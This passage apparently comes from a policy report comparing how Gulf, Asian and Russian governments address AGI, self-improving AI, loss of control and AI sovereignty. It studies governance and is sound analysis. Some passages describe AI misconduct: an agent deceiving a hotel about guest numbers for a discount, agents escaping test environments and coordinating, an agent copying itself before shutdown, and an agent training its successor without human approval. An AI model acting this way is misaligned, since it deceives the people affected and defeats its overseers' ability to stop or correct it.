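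The sentence "The actions we take today are still very much under human control" is about people's actions, though it sounds like a reference to human control of AI systems. The surrounding passage argues that the country still has time to shape its future with AI according to its own values. "Still" suggests that this opportunity might close, but the document does not explain what would close it.

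A more relevant passage in the strategy notes that public debate often focuses on whether AI could take over important human decisions, such as whether to go to war or who receives medication. That scenario resembles what the International AI Safety Report calls "passive" loss of control. The strategy proposes that the government help design AI systems and look for unintended consequences in advance. It also asks a national council on AI and blockchain to review "global risks from AI", without listing any.

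The strategy's most practical safety idea is a certificate for safe, efficient and verified AI, called the "UAI Seal of Approval". A hospital choosing between two programs for reading X-rays could prefer the one with the seal, which would give developers a commercial reason to accept testing. But the strategy does not require companies to obtain the seal before selling AI.

### Dubai's principles of 2019

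Dubai, one of the seven emirates, has its own AI principles. *Artificial Intelligence Principles & Ethics*, from the city's digital office, Smart Dubai, groups them under ethics, security, humanity and inclusiveness. The principles are part of an Ethical AI Toolkit launched in January 2019. *Case study of the U4SSC Guiding principles for artificial intelligence in cities* (Song, 2023) restates the commitments under each heading. Song worked for the Dubai Digital Authority, which succeeded Smart Dubai.

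Three of the commitments bear on human control:

- "AI systems will be safe, secure, and controllable by humans" (security).
- "AI systems should not be able to autonomously hurt, destroy or deceive humans" (security).
- There should be a plan for "a future in which AI systems become increasingly intelligent" (humanity).

The second commitment is the most demanding. The word "autonomously" limits it to what AI does on its own, which excludes misuse by people. The words "be able to" set a standard for what a system can do, whatever its developer intended. Suppose a travel agency's AI has found that it can get a discount by overstating the number of guests, so it tells a hotel that it is booking for 40 when it has only four. It has deceived the hotel's staff without anyone telling it to lie.

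Read literally, the standard would exclude many current AI agents. China's Framework 3.0 records deceptive behaviour in existing models, and a developer would find it very hard to prove that a capable model could never deceive anyone. A regulator enforcing the rule would probably have to ask for something weaker, such as evidence that deception is rare and that people can detect it.

The commitment to plan ahead is weaker, because it does not assign the plan to any official, set a date or describe what the plan should contain. "Increasingly intelligent" could cover anything from a better customer-service program to AGI. Song's case study only summarizes the toolkit, so we cannot tell from it whether the full principles mention AGI or self-improvement. According to the UAE government's website, Dubai's principles also call for AI to be aligned with human values "in both the long and short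 term", which suggests that the drafters had more than existing products in mind.

The detailed guidelines expand only on the ethics heading, explaining how to make AI fair, accountable, transparent and explainable. They do not help with any of the three commitments. The toolkit's self-assessment questionnaire uses the same guidelines, so a developer could get a good score without anyone having tested whether people can stop the system or whether it deceives them.

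This matters because the questionnaire is the part of the toolkit that officials have used. Song reports that Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority made the toolkit compulsory for all its AI systems and applied the questionnaire to 15 projects, which revealed ethical shortcomings that staff had overlooked. These results are better evidence of practical effect than a count of signatories, such as the one for Russia's ethics code. The Authority's decision also shows that a voluntary text can become binding inside one organisation without a new law.

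Elsewhere, the toolkit is advice. In its launch announcement, Smart Dubai (2019) invited criticism from the AI community and promised an advisory board to keep improving the guidelines. Zawya's *Dubai leads the charge in AI ethics and data governance* reports that Al Falasi, the director of Dubai's AI centre, said at a later event that nobody will abide by a framework unless it becomes law. The transport authority is a counterexample, though a government body has less reason to resist government advice than a private company does.

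### The charter and the international position of 2024

The UAE's federal government issued two general statements on AI in 2024. One of them, *The UAE Charter for the Development & Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in July, is a "guiding framework" of 12 short principles. None of the principles mentions AGI, recursive self-improvement or loss of control.

The charter's safety principle encourages "modifying or removing systems that pose risks". This could apply to an agent that keeps exceeding its permissions, and removal is a stronger remedy than the transparency and training that many ethics codes recommend. However, the charter does not specify who decides that a system is risky or who removes it. The human oversight principle has a narrower purpose, to correct errors and biases, so a clerk who checks an AI's decisions on housing applications would satisfy it.

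Under the tenth principle, "Peaceful Coexistence with AI", technology should improve people's lives without compromising "human security or fundamental rights". This condition covers ordinary technology too, since a badly designed surveillance camera could violate it. The title, however, seems to present AI as a party that might turn hostile, because "peaceful coexistence" was a Cold War phrase for relations between rival states.

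The second statement, the UAE government's *UAE Position on AI Policy* (2024), sets out what the country will support abroad. The Cabinet approved it (Cabral, 2024, *UAE's new international AI policy aims to prevent misuse of technology*). It builds on the charter and does not name any of the three ideas either.

Its strongest proposal is for international rules that hold countries accountable for developing AI tools "intended to harm or destabilize nations". The word "intended" makes this a rule against hostile governments. It would apply to a state that built an AI to flood its neighbour's electricity market with false orders, but not to a power company whose trading agent unintentionally did the same damage while trying to make a profit.

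The policy also calls for "checkpoints within AI tools" so that governments can verify compliance with ethical standards and respond to violations. If a bank used a foreign model to approve loans, for example, a checkpoint might log the model's decisions for the regulator to inspect. The same mechanism could hold back an agent's riskier actions until a person approved them, although the policy does not call for this. Checkpoints would also give the Emirates some authority over imported technology, if the foreign developer agreed to build them.

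The sixth and last principle is "Safety" in the official English text, but the paragraph under it begins with a commitment to "artificial intelligence security" and gives the national Cybersecurity Council as its main domestic example. Cabral lists the principle as "security". The UAE government's web summary, *The UAE's International Stance on Artificial Intelligence Policy*, changes the opening commitment to "the safety of AI use" but keeps the same example. Arabic normally has separate words for safety (*salama*) and security (*amn*), so translation is a less convincing explanation for this mixture than it would be in a Chinese text. The drafters may have regarded good cybersecurity as most of what AI safety requires. Cybersecurity protects a model from theft and sabotage, but it is not designed to deal with a model that causes trouble by itself.

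The policy does refer to a wider idea of safety in its ethics section, which summarises the UAE government's *AI Ethics Principles & Guidelines* (2022). The summary says there are eight principles but lists nine, with robustness and safety as separate items. The guidelines themselves put both under one heading, "Robust, Safe and Secure AI", which would account for the extra item. They also repeat Dubai's promise to make AI "as explainable as technically possible". According to Song, the federal AI office wrote the guidelines with Dubai's AI Lab and drew on the city's earlier work.

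### General AI in a glossary

*Towards a Future of Responsible AI* (2025), a white paper from the UAE government's national AI office, defines general AI as a machine that can perform "any intellectual, physical, and even emotional task that a human being could". This is stricter than the definitions by Bengio and colleagues and by Google DeepMind, which concern cognitive tasks. Under the UAE definition, a program that surpassed every accountant, lawyer and physicist would not qualify unless it could also perform physical and emotional tasks.

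The glossary defines AGI, but the main text never uses the term. A government that used this definition to decide when to act on AGI might wait for robots to improve long after software had begun to transform research. The glossary also notes that some AI systems can improve their performance after training, which describes ordinary learning.

The white paper records a round table at the World Governments Summit, an annual meeting in the Emirates. It is not a statement of policy, although the AI minister wrote its foreword. The participants included ministers and officials from several countries, as well as Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Alexander Karp of the data company Palantir, and senior figures from Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Many of those discussing regulation therefore worked for companies it would affect.

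According to the white paper, the delegates' "consistent message" was that "there is nothing to fear from AI" because it has a limited ability to deal with the real world. They said the language models of the time could not reason or plan and lacked persistent memory and common sense. One of the delegates was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had long made a similar argument in public.

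This reassurance depends on AI remaining limited, but the delegates recommended a new architecture with memory, reasoning and an understanding of the world, and expected significant progress within five years. They regarded such a system as safer because it would make fewer mistakes. That is true of a medical program that invents facts, but an AI with better plans and a lasting memory would also be harder to stop if it pursued the wrong goal.

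The factual premise has also become weaker since then, because Chinese and Indian sources describe agents that escaped from isolated test environments and coordinated with one another in 2026, which requires at least some planning. The white paper leaves the delegates room to change their minds, since they also agreed that people need to understand the consequences of AI more fully as it improves.

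The delegates wanted to keep a human in the loop to get better solutions, rather than to prevent loss of control. They thought AI that relies only on data might produce easy solutions, whereas a person might contribute a more creative one. They suggested that several language models trained on different data could have a similar effect by discussing a problem with one another before answering. India's committee, by contrast, listed coordination between AI systems as a possible source of loss of control.

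Several delegates argued for open-source AI by comparing it to Linux, the free operating system behind most of the internet. Linux became reliable without strict regulation, partly because anyone can inspect and repair it. The comparison is weaker for AI models because a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read the way programmers read Linux's code, and because Linux does not make plans of its own.

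### Money, energy and sites in exchange for chips and models

The Emirati strategy acknowledged that in 2018 the country ranked 35th in the world for investment in research and development and had no long academic tradition to supply researchers. Investors saw the Emirates as a promising source of foreign investment but not as a leading destination for it. The government therefore planned incentives for foreign AI companies to open offices, work with local firms and transfer technology.

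The Emirates try to gain technological sovereignty by turning foreign technology into local ability, whereas Russia's form of sovereignty depends on who owns and trains a model. For example, a foreign company might test a ship-scheduling system at Jebel Ali, the largest port in the Middle East. The company would get data and a demanding first customer, and the port's engineers would learn to run such systems and perhaps later build their own.

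The same approach has since grown from pilots to very large data centres. In May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The Abu Dhabi technology group G42 is building it, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle were to operate the first large cluster. The same month, Saudi Arabia's state investment fund launched an AI company, Humain, which also buys American chips.

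Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, also invested in the AI developer Anthropic in September 2025. The stake gives Qatar a share of any profits and perhaps closer contact with the company, but it does not by itself give Qatar the right to run Anthropic's models on its own servers or inspect them for dangerous behaviour.

### How a Saudi data embassy would work

A data embassy is a data centre in one country that holds data under another country's law. Estonia pioneered the idea by storing copies of important government records in Luxembourg, so that the state could keep working after an invasion or a major cyberattack. Saudi Arabia wants to turn the arrangement into an industry. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation in April 2025, with three types of hub:

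| Type of hub | Who uses it | How foreign law comes to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own data and services | An agreement between the two governments |
| Extended | Customers of an operator that the foreign government accepts | An agreement between the governments, and a further one with the operator |
| Virtual | Customers of an approved service provider in Saudi Arabia | The provider's customers have their content under the law of a designated foreign state |

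Suppose that Kenya wanted a backup of its tax records in a private hub near Riyadh. The process would go roughly like this:

1. Kenya and Saudi Arabia sign an agreement that identifies the data centre and sets out its legal privileges.
2. Kenya moves a copy of the records there. The building stands on Saudi soil and uses Saudi electricity.
3. Kenyan law governs the records. If investigators want to see a taxpayer's file, they need authority under Kenyan law, and an ordinary Saudi court order is not enough.
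4. If the two governments fall out, they have to settle the matter under their agreement. Kenya would be wise to have another copy elsewhere.

An extended hub would apply this idea to commercial customers. If both governments agreed, an American cloud company operating in Saudi Arabia could serve a bank while American law governed the bank's data. A virtual hub would rely more on Saudi courts, which would help enforce orders from the designated foreign state's courts.

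Saudi Arabia would give up some authority over data to attract the companies and governments that own it. The Saudi government would still control the land, the power supply and the decision whether to admit them, and its sovereignty would come from others needing it as a host. Russia, by contrast, requires the data centres for its favoured models to be in Russia and under Russian ownership.

Data embassies could also complicate human control of AI. A model's parameters are data, so a foreign government could run an AI agent in its hub. If the agent began attacking other networks, the foreign government would have the clearest legal authority over it, but Saudi engineers would be closest to the power switch. Cutting the power might violate the hub's privileges, but waiting for permission might give the agent time to copy itself elsewhere. The two governments could solve this by including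 an emergency shutdown clause in their agreement.

### Saudi and Qatari policy texts

Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority launched a national strategy for both fields in 2020, with goals similar to those of the Emirates. By 2030 the country aims to rank among the top 15 in AI, train 20,000 specialists and attract about $20 billion in investment. The 2023 version of the authority's AI ethics principles sorts systems by risk and rules out those whose risk is "unacceptable". Like India's approach, this could in principle cover a runaway system without naming one, if officials judged its risk unacceptable.

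Qatar published a national AI strategy in 2019, organised around education, access to data, jobs, business, research and ethics. In 2024, its National Cyber Security Agency issued guidelines on adopting and using AI securely. Protecting an AI system from hackers is a different task from keeping a capable agent under control, although both require the operator to know what the system can access.

The investments and hosting plans do not show how Saudi or Qatari officials regard AGI, recursive self-improvement or loss of control. A law about data centres would be unlikely to discuss these subjects. The Emirates' silence on them is not evidence of its neighbours' views either, because the three governments write their policies separately and compete for many of the same companies.

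### Does hosting create dependence?

The main objection to sovereignty through hosting is that the host country still doesn't own the most important parts. The United States extended its licensing rules for advanced AI chips to the Gulf in 2023, so a change in US policy could delay an Emirati data centre regardless of Abu Dhabi's wealth. American companies could also withdraw a model or stop maintaining the software that runs it.

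Access can also come with political conditions. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the Emirati group had begun removing Chinese equipment from its systems to satisfy American concerns. G42 gained a powerful partner but had less freedom to choose its suppliers. Japan treats sovereignty as the ability to switch between suppliers, so by its standard G42 lost some sovereignty.

Emirati documents raise concerns about dependence on foreign technology. The strategy called for local start-ups so that the economy would not be "reliant on adapting imported ideas and products". Delegates at the round table worried that the major AI and cloud providers focus on a few countries, whose rules could then harm everyone else and create a world of "have and have not". The 2024 position calls for faster development of "indigenous AI tools", though the government's web summary uses the milder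 word "local".

Open-source models are the most practical part of the official answer. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, released its Falcon language model as open source, and the 2024 position presents this as a contribution to the global AI community. As in Japan's plan, open models also protect the country if a foreign supplier cuts off access. Delegates thought the world needed only a few foundation models, which countries could adapt to their own languages, so a small state would not have to pay for every stage of development.

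The official answer is weakest on chips, however, because a copied model still needs them. Existing processors would keep working after an export ban, but they would eventually fail, and the country could not easily expand. Open models therefore protect what the Emirates already has better than they protect its plans for growth.

Supporters of the hosting strategy can also argue that AI companies and their hosts depend on each other. The companies need capital and electricity, and they cannot quickly move their processors once they have installed them in a data centre. This gives the host some leverage, but mostly after the chips have arrived. Before then, a company can build its next data centre in a rival host country with spare power, perhaps a neighbouring Gulf state.

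The bargain makes sense for countries that could not have produced frontier chips and models on their own within a few years. It gives them more computing power and experience, and Falcon shows that some of this can become local ability. But it leaves the Gulf states less independent than the word "sovereign" suggests, particularly if most of the capacity they host serves foreign customers.

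## Sovereignty, safety or both: the documents compared

The table compares the main official texts of the seven governments.

| Government | AGI | Self-improvement | Loss of control | Form of sovereignty | Strongest binding text | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Goal and risk | In the title of an ethics clause (2021) | Unspecified "threats" from strong AI | Russian owners, developers and data centres | AI law of 2026 | Outside the ethics code |
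| China | Research aim | A trend already under way (2026) | A principle since 2025 | Its own chips and software; export controls | Cybersecurity Law, as amended | Civil and military AI to develop together (2017 plan) |
| Japan | Absent | "AI creating AI", as progress | Absent | Choice between suppliers; being needed abroad | AI Act of 2025, without penalties | Defence systems that nobody can cut off |
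| India | Absent | Absent | On the list of risks | Affordable chips, data and models | Rules on AI-generated media (2026) | Possible preference for Indian models |
| UAE | In a glossary | Absent | Absent, though Dubai wants AI "controllable by humans" | Hosting foreign technology and learning from it | Data protection law of 2021 | Rules against AI "intended to harm or destabilize nations" |
| Saudi Arabia | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Hosting other countries' data under their law | Data protection law of 2023 | Unclear |
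| Qatar | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Stakes in foreign developers | Data protection law of 2016 | Unclear |

"Absent" means absent from a government's main AI texts, which for Japan are the two Basic Plans. "Unclear" means the evidence described earlier supports no conclusion either way.

The binding texts are mostly about subjects other than general AI, self-improvement and loss of control. India's rules deal with deepfakes and similar media, and Russia's law mainly supports Russian developers. The Gulf entries are data protection laws because no Gulf state had a comprehensive AI law by January 2025, according to *AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025).

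Military use gets little attention, and governments often treat it as a question of supply. Russia's ethics code does not cover military use, including autonomous drones like those Bondar (2026) describes in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) found national security among the goals of only 15 of 74 strategies. They suggest that governments may cover it in separate security strategies, so the last column probably understates what these governments have written about military AI.

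The sovereignty column contains several kinds of claim. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes four. One is a government's ability to control what crosses its borders, such as data, goods and money. Russia's rule on data centres and China's draft export controls are claims of this kind. Saudi Arabia's data embassies would do the opposite by letting foreign data into the country under foreign law.

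*Sovereign AI* (2025) argues that AI sovereignty is a matter of degree and depends on how a country spends money, builds institutions and works with others. This view fits India, where the IndiaAI Mission (about $1.14 billion) pays for computing power while private firms such as Sarvam AI build the models. Russia's law instead makes sovereignty a status that a model either has or lacks.

### A model trains its successor

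Suppose a company gives an AI agent that programs well the use of a data centre for a month and asks it to build a better version of itself. The agent rewrites the training software, picks the data and trains a successor, which takes over the job and starts work on the next version, all without a person approving any of the changes.

Recursive self-improvement means that each version of an AI model is better at building the next. The company has not yet lost control, because it can still cut the power, but its staff may not know why the newest model behaves as it does.

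In Russia, the outcome depends on whether the company wants state support. For a model to have sovereign status, a Russian company must carry out the "definition and modification of its characteristics" throughout the model's life, in Denuo's wording. An official could object that the AI agent, rather than the company, made the changes. That objection would probably fail because, according to Pepeliaev Group, only a business can be a developer under the law, and the agent is the company's tool. The official would have a better case if the agent ran on a Chinese model, since a sovereign model must come entirely from a Russian developer. The clause restricts the nationality of whoever changes the model but does not require a person to approve the changes.

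Sovereign status also requires the developer to be able to reproduce the whole development process, including training. This condition would be more useful for safety, though its purpose is presumably to ensure that Russia could rebuild the model without foreign help. The company would need a record of what the agent did, so if the fifth model in the series turned out to deceive its users, engineers could look for the change that caused it. The condition does not apply to national models. Developers of both sovereign and national models must write rules for updating them, but a company could apparently write rules under which the model updates itself.

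*Russia adopted its first AI law* (Kurbanov and Mikheeva, 2026) reports that companies will be liable for breaking the law but that the authorities have not yet set specific penalties. A draft government resolution would make the Ministry of Digital Development the main regulator. For now, the government could probably exert the most pressure by refusing the successor its special status.

A company that never applied for that status would have no safety duties under the law. If it had signed the ethics code, it would be expected to let people cancel significant decisions at any stage under clause 3.1. Clause 2.9 has self-improvement in its title, but both clauses are voluntary. Russia could close the gap by adding a category for highly capable models, since Thotahewage and Tarasenko point out that the law allows categories other than sovereign and national models.

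China's text fits the case best. Framework 3.0 calls for vigilance about recursive self-improvement, and version 2.0 had already recommended human control at critical stages of an AI system. Sheehan and Singer note that this recommendation comes first in the appendix on trustworthy AI. Training a successor is surely a critical stage, so the company would be ignoring official advice. The framework also proposes a system for assessing AI safety, which might eventually make someone responsible for testing the successor. In October 2025, however, Sheehan and Singer judged that China's evaluation of frontier risks lagged behind the United States'.

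Ethics review is the compulsory part in China. An ethics committee would have to review the project if it counted as sensitive research, but the second review, by outside experts, might not apply because the agent writes software in an ordinary office.

Japan's government has described AI that creates AI but has not asked anyone to act on it. Under the country's AI Act, officials could investigate a company developing such a system and advise it to have a person approve the system's changes, but they could not fine the company for refusing. A bill now in preparation would add penalties, and a successor system trained to write excellent code might well be capable enough to be covered.

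India's guidelines recommend steps to "require human oversight" but don't specify who should require it. They also recommend keeping a human in the loop at critical decision points, which would help if the company treated a change to its training method as a critical decision. The binding duties apply later. For example, the cybersecurity rules would require a report if the resulting AI system broke into another firm's network.

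In the Emirates, the charter's principle of human oversight would apply, but only as guidance. A company in the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own commercial laws, would also have to consider a binding regulation on processing personal data with autonomous systems. The centre introduced it in September 2023, and Albous and colleagues describe it as the first of its kind in the region. The regulation would matter if the agent trained its successor on customers' records. If the agent used only public computer code, the regulation would have little relevance, and the Saudi and Qatari data protection laws probably wouldn't have much either.

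None of these texts clearly makes it illegal to let a model train its successor without human approval. The governments differ in when they might find out. China's government has the best chance of hearing about the project beforehand, through an ethics committee. Russia's might learn of it when the company applied for status for the new model, and India's after an incident.

### What the governments are protecting

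These documents can be read as concerned mainly with sovereignty, with safety language included for show. If so, binding rules should deal with ownership and supply, while safety passages should burden no one. Much of the evidence fits. Russia's law specifies who must own a data centre but is vague about what makes a model safe. BABL AI's *Russia Updates National AI Strategy* reports that Russia's 2024 decree gave officials until 1 July 2024 to add AI development to a national programme on the data economy. The ethics code, however, sets no deadline for preventing threats from strong AI. China's advice on loss of control is voluntary, but its export controls will bind companies.

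Passages included only for show should be easy to see, however, and some of these are not. India's committee discussed loss of control in the full guidelines but left it out of the overview at the front, which more people will read. Japan could easily have added a sentence about runaway AI to its Basic Plan but did not, yet it is now preparing a law with penalties. China's standards committee wrote more about loss of control in each edition of its framework. The latest edition describes behaviour that casts doubt on the committee's own earlier remedies, which the committee had no need to include if it only wanted to sound responsible.

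Some official documents address both sovereignty and safety. India's guidelines cover both subsidised chips and loss of control, and Japan's second plan covers both dependence on suppliers and chains of malfunctions. China comes close to separating the two concerns, with general AI as a research aim in its plans and the dangers in its framework, but two editions of the framework also list foreign export restrictions as an AI risk.

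Sovereignty and safety are therefore easier to separate by chapter than by document. In the Indian and Japanese documents, the chapters on sovereignty and those on safety hardly depend on each other. India could end its chip subsidies without changing its advice on human oversight, and Japan could test models for dangerous behaviour even if it made every chip at home.

A government may also treat human control of AI and state control of AI as one problem. The same measures would then serve both purposes, and the usual answer to a dangerous AI would be more state authority. Russia fits this description well. Clause 2.9 of its ethics code puts the use of strong AI under state control in response to the threats it poses. Kurbanov and Mikheeva list "ensuring safety and technological independence" as a single objective of the AI law. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina describe AI ethics in Russia as a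 managerial and regulatory tool for balancing technological development with social stability.

China also fits in part, since an AI that escaped human control would escape the Party's control too. Japan fits badly, because a ministry that can switch between models gains more choice as a customer but no authority over the companies that build them. Saudi Arabia would give up some state authority under its plan to host data governed by foreign law.

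The successor example helps distinguish these readings because the company, the model and the data centre could all be domestic. If safety were only for show, the government would have little to ask of such a company. If human control and state control were the same problem, the government would want authority over the model but might be satisfied once a loyal company owned it. If safety mattered apart from sovereignty, the government would want evidence that the model stops on command, whoever owned it.

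China's framework recommends emergency controls and testing for domestic models as well as foreign ones. This is good evidence of concern for safety for its own sake, even though other parts of the framework serve the Party. Russia's law calls for safety measures from the developers of approved models but does not list them. The government's detailed regulations, the first of which Thotahewage and Tarasenko expected in autumn 2026, will therefore be better evidence of its priorities than the law. So far, Russia's texts best fit the reading that sovereignty and safety are a single problem, while India's and Japan's treat them separately. The Gulf texts contain too little about loss of control to decide between these readings.

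### Why the texts differ

Governments do not seem to worry about self-improving AI only when their own companies can build it. China, which has strong developers, names the danger, and India, which has no frontier developer, does not. But Russia's ethics code used the term in 2021, and five years later bne IntelliNews wrote that the country had made almost no progress in developing AI. Japan also described AI that creates AI while relying heavily on foreign models.

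The Gulf provides another exception. Bahrain's AI strategy, as quoted by Albous and colleagues, says that "Humans should always be in control of AI systems and their use". The Emirates' strategy has no such rule, although developers there have built large language models such as Falcon and Jais.

Weak capacity may even make such a clause easier to adopt. No Russian company was close to strong AI in 2021, so Sberbank and Yandex could sign the code without changing any project. A company whose agents already train models would have reason to object to a strict rule. Capacity may therefore affect how binding a rule is more than whether a text mentions the danger. China's detailed but voluntary framework fits this explanation, since a binding version would affect Chinese companies. Japan's bill also fits, because many of the companies it would affect most are American.

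Dependence on foreign chips helps explain why the governments seek different kinds of sovereignty. Russia and China face American restrictions on chips, so they want technology that no foreign government can withhold. Japan, India and the Gulf states can still buy from American suppliers, and they aim for choice, low prices or favorable terms. Dependence cannot explain why only some governments name loss of control, since all seven rely to some extent on foreign chips or the tools to make them.

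Russia's rules also depend on what its industry can supply. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) reviews research on AI sovereignty, including studies that look for dependence at each layer, from raw materials and chips to models and applications. Russia's law protects models and data centres but apparently does not require Russian chips, a requirement very few models could meet.

A country's form of government poorly predicts whether its documents mention loss of control. China, a one-party state, and India, a democracy, both mention it, while Japan, also a democracy, and the Emirates, a federation of monarchies, do not in their main texts. Form of government better predicts what else counts as safety. Russia checks models for traditional values and China tests them for political content, but neither India's guidelines nor Japan's plans propose such a test.

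Mikhailovsky and Seredkina offer a cultural explanation, connecting Chinese AI ethics with a Confucian ideal of social harmony and Russian ethics with the collective good. This might help explain the checks on content, but not the timing of China's concern about loss of control. The Confucian ideal is centuries old, while the framework's principle on loss of control dates from 2025, when AI was becoming much more capable.

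The type of document explains more of the differences than a country's capacity or form of government does. Development plans and laws that support industry rarely mention loss of control, while ethics codes and risk frameworks often discuss human control. The pattern also appears within countries, where capacity and form of government are the same. China's safety framework contains much more about loss of control than its five-year plan. Japan's 2017 draft guidelines cover shutdown and disconnection, which its 2026 plan omits. Dubai's principles require AI that people can control, but the Emirati strategy does not.

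India's guidelines and the Emirati charter are exceptions. The guidelines put development first but still discuss loss of control, and the charter is an ethics text that omits it. Even so, some apparent differences between countries come from which documents are compared. Comparing China's safety framework with Japan's Basic Plan suggests that China worries far more about runaway AI, while comparing China's five-year plan with Japan's 2017 guidelines suggests the opposite.

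### What published comparisons find

Faveri and Bhasin compared many more strategies in less detail. They looked for national AI strategies in 205 countries and territories and found 95. They analysed 74 national documents available in English, including updates, and three regional strategies. They read each one for its goals, methods and principles, copied the supporting passages, and recorded each feature as present or absent.

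| Feature | Strategies that have it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

By this measure, governments in Asia, Russia or the Gulf are not unusual in putting development first. The study is less useful for comparing how documents treat AGI, self-improvement and loss of control, because its list of features has no entry for any of them, or for sovereignty. "Ensure Safety and Security" is a single entry, so a strategy that protects servers from hackers could get the same mark as one that calls for people to be able to stop an AI. Faveri and Bhasin also leave out plans in which AI is only one subject, which would exclude China's five-year plan and its line on general AI. They suggest that future studies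 add computing access, sovereign data infrastructure and AI safety frameworks.

A document can also mention an issue without providing a way to address it. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina cite a study by Roche and colleagues of more than sixty AI strategies and programmes from governments, companies and international organisations. Nearly 80% of the documents referred to diversity and inclusion, but only about 20% had concrete mechanisms for them. Similarly, China and India both name loss of control, but neither requires a developer to prove that a model will stop when told to.

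Albous and colleagues studied the six Gulf strategies published between 2018 and 2024. Two of them coded the documents with a fixed list of themes and agreed well (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.78 out of 1). They found human oversight and control in the strategies of the UAE, Bahrain and Oman, but not in those of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait.

They also weighted each principle by how rare it was. If $n$ of the six strategies mention a principle, its weight is $\ln(6/n)$. Privacy appears in all six, so its weight is $\ln(6/6) = 0$. Human oversight appears in three and gets $\ln(6/3) \approx 0.69$. "Benefit to humanity" appears only in Qatar's strategy and gets $\ln(6/1) \approx 1.79$. A high weight means that few of the strategies mention a principle, and isn't evidence that a government cares more about it than about privacy.

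Keyword searches can also mislead. A simple search would count the Emirati strategy's phrase "under human control" as support for human oversight of AI but miss its passage about AI taking over important decisions. It would also count "controllable" in Chinese plans where the word refers only to supply. Albous and colleagues warn that word frequency can overstate some terms and hide others that matter more.

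Some researchers rely more on software. In topic modelling, a program finds words that tend to occur together and treats each group as a theme. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) describes an early study that applied topic modelling to 12 national strategies to identify governments' priorities. Another study used the method on policies from China, the European Union and the United States and found significant differences in emphasis. *Strategic AI Governance* (2024) used a program called Leximancer to map the concepts in leading nations' strategies. The main themes it found included data, technology and government, which almost any AI strategy would discuss.

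These methods are good at finding what governments repeat, but they can easily miss what a government writes only once. China's 2017 plan has one line on general AI, and Japan's second plan mentions "AI creating AI" once, without any of the usual terms for self-improvement. Researchers can reduce this problem by also reading the texts, and *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) lists several studies that combine software with manual analysis.

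Using chatbots to help classify countries' approaches to sovereign AI is a less reliable method. A group led by Gu Chao of Peking University did this with Chinese chatbots, and rated both central control in Russia and collaboration between the state, companies and researchers in China as high. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina, who discuss the group's work, used ChatGPT for a similar classification and got moderate ratings for both. The different answers are better evidence of bias in the chatbots than of anything in the two countries' policies.

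Close reading, unlike counting, can make a rare sentence seem more important than it is. Anyone who searches Russian documents for self-improvement will find clause 2.9, and may give it more weight than Russian officials have. A reader could also overrate the striking warnings about loss of control in India's guidelines, because the action plan has no item on human oversight. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) notes that researchers have paid little attention to how governments turn foresight into plans for action. Studying that would require evidence from ministries and companies as well as from the strategies.

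## What these governments have agreed with others, and what their framing allows

The seven governments have signed summit declarations, joined rival organisations and, in China's case, opened talks with the United States. Hardly any of this obliges anyone to control an AI system, but the wording shows what each government would accept on human control when it had to agree on a text with others.

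### How the summit wording changed

The series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union warned that frontier AI might bring "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same sentence mentions intentional misuse separately, and the declaration says the harm could be catastrophic whether anyone intended it or not. China, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates took part, but Russia and Qatar did not. The governments made modest practical promises to cooperate on research and write their own policies, which might differ according to "national circumstances".

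Ministers went further in May 2024, when the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) listed a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" as a possible severe risk. Its examples include deceiving people, getting around safeguards, and "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission".

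Testing an AI's capability is different from testing its propensity. A warehouse's scheduling agent might be able to copy itself to another computer but never try, so anyone who only watched its normal work would miss the capability. The ministers' closest reference to recursive self-improvement was "adaptation", a term that covers an AI rewriting its own training program without permission but also one that merely changes a setting.

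India, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates joined the Seoul statement. The ministers hoped to have proposals by the next summit for the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe. China, which had joined at Bletchley, is not among the statement's 27 countries. It probably did not object to the statement's concern about AI that replicates itself, since the first version of its own AI Safety Governance Framework also listed such AI four months later.

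That summit took place in Paris in February 2025. According to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), the Paris declaration had 61 signatories, including China and India, and its priorities were safe, ethical, open and inclusive AI. The United States and Britain did not sign.

A year later, the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi produced the declaration with the most supporters and the weakest wording on control. The declaration does not mention loss of control, human oversight, frontier AI or thresholds. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the English text, and "voluntary" appears ten times. The passage on trustworthy AI refers to "potential security aspects" and "industry-led voluntary measures". The participants promise to work together "while respecting national sovereignty".

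Russia, China, Japan, India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and the United States all endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Qatar is not on a published list of 89 countries and organisations that did. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, an Indian public information page, gives a total of 91, so more may have endorsed it since that list was published.

| Summit | Which of the seven joined | Wording on control |
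|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | China, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, UAE | "Issues of control", with possibly catastrophic harm |
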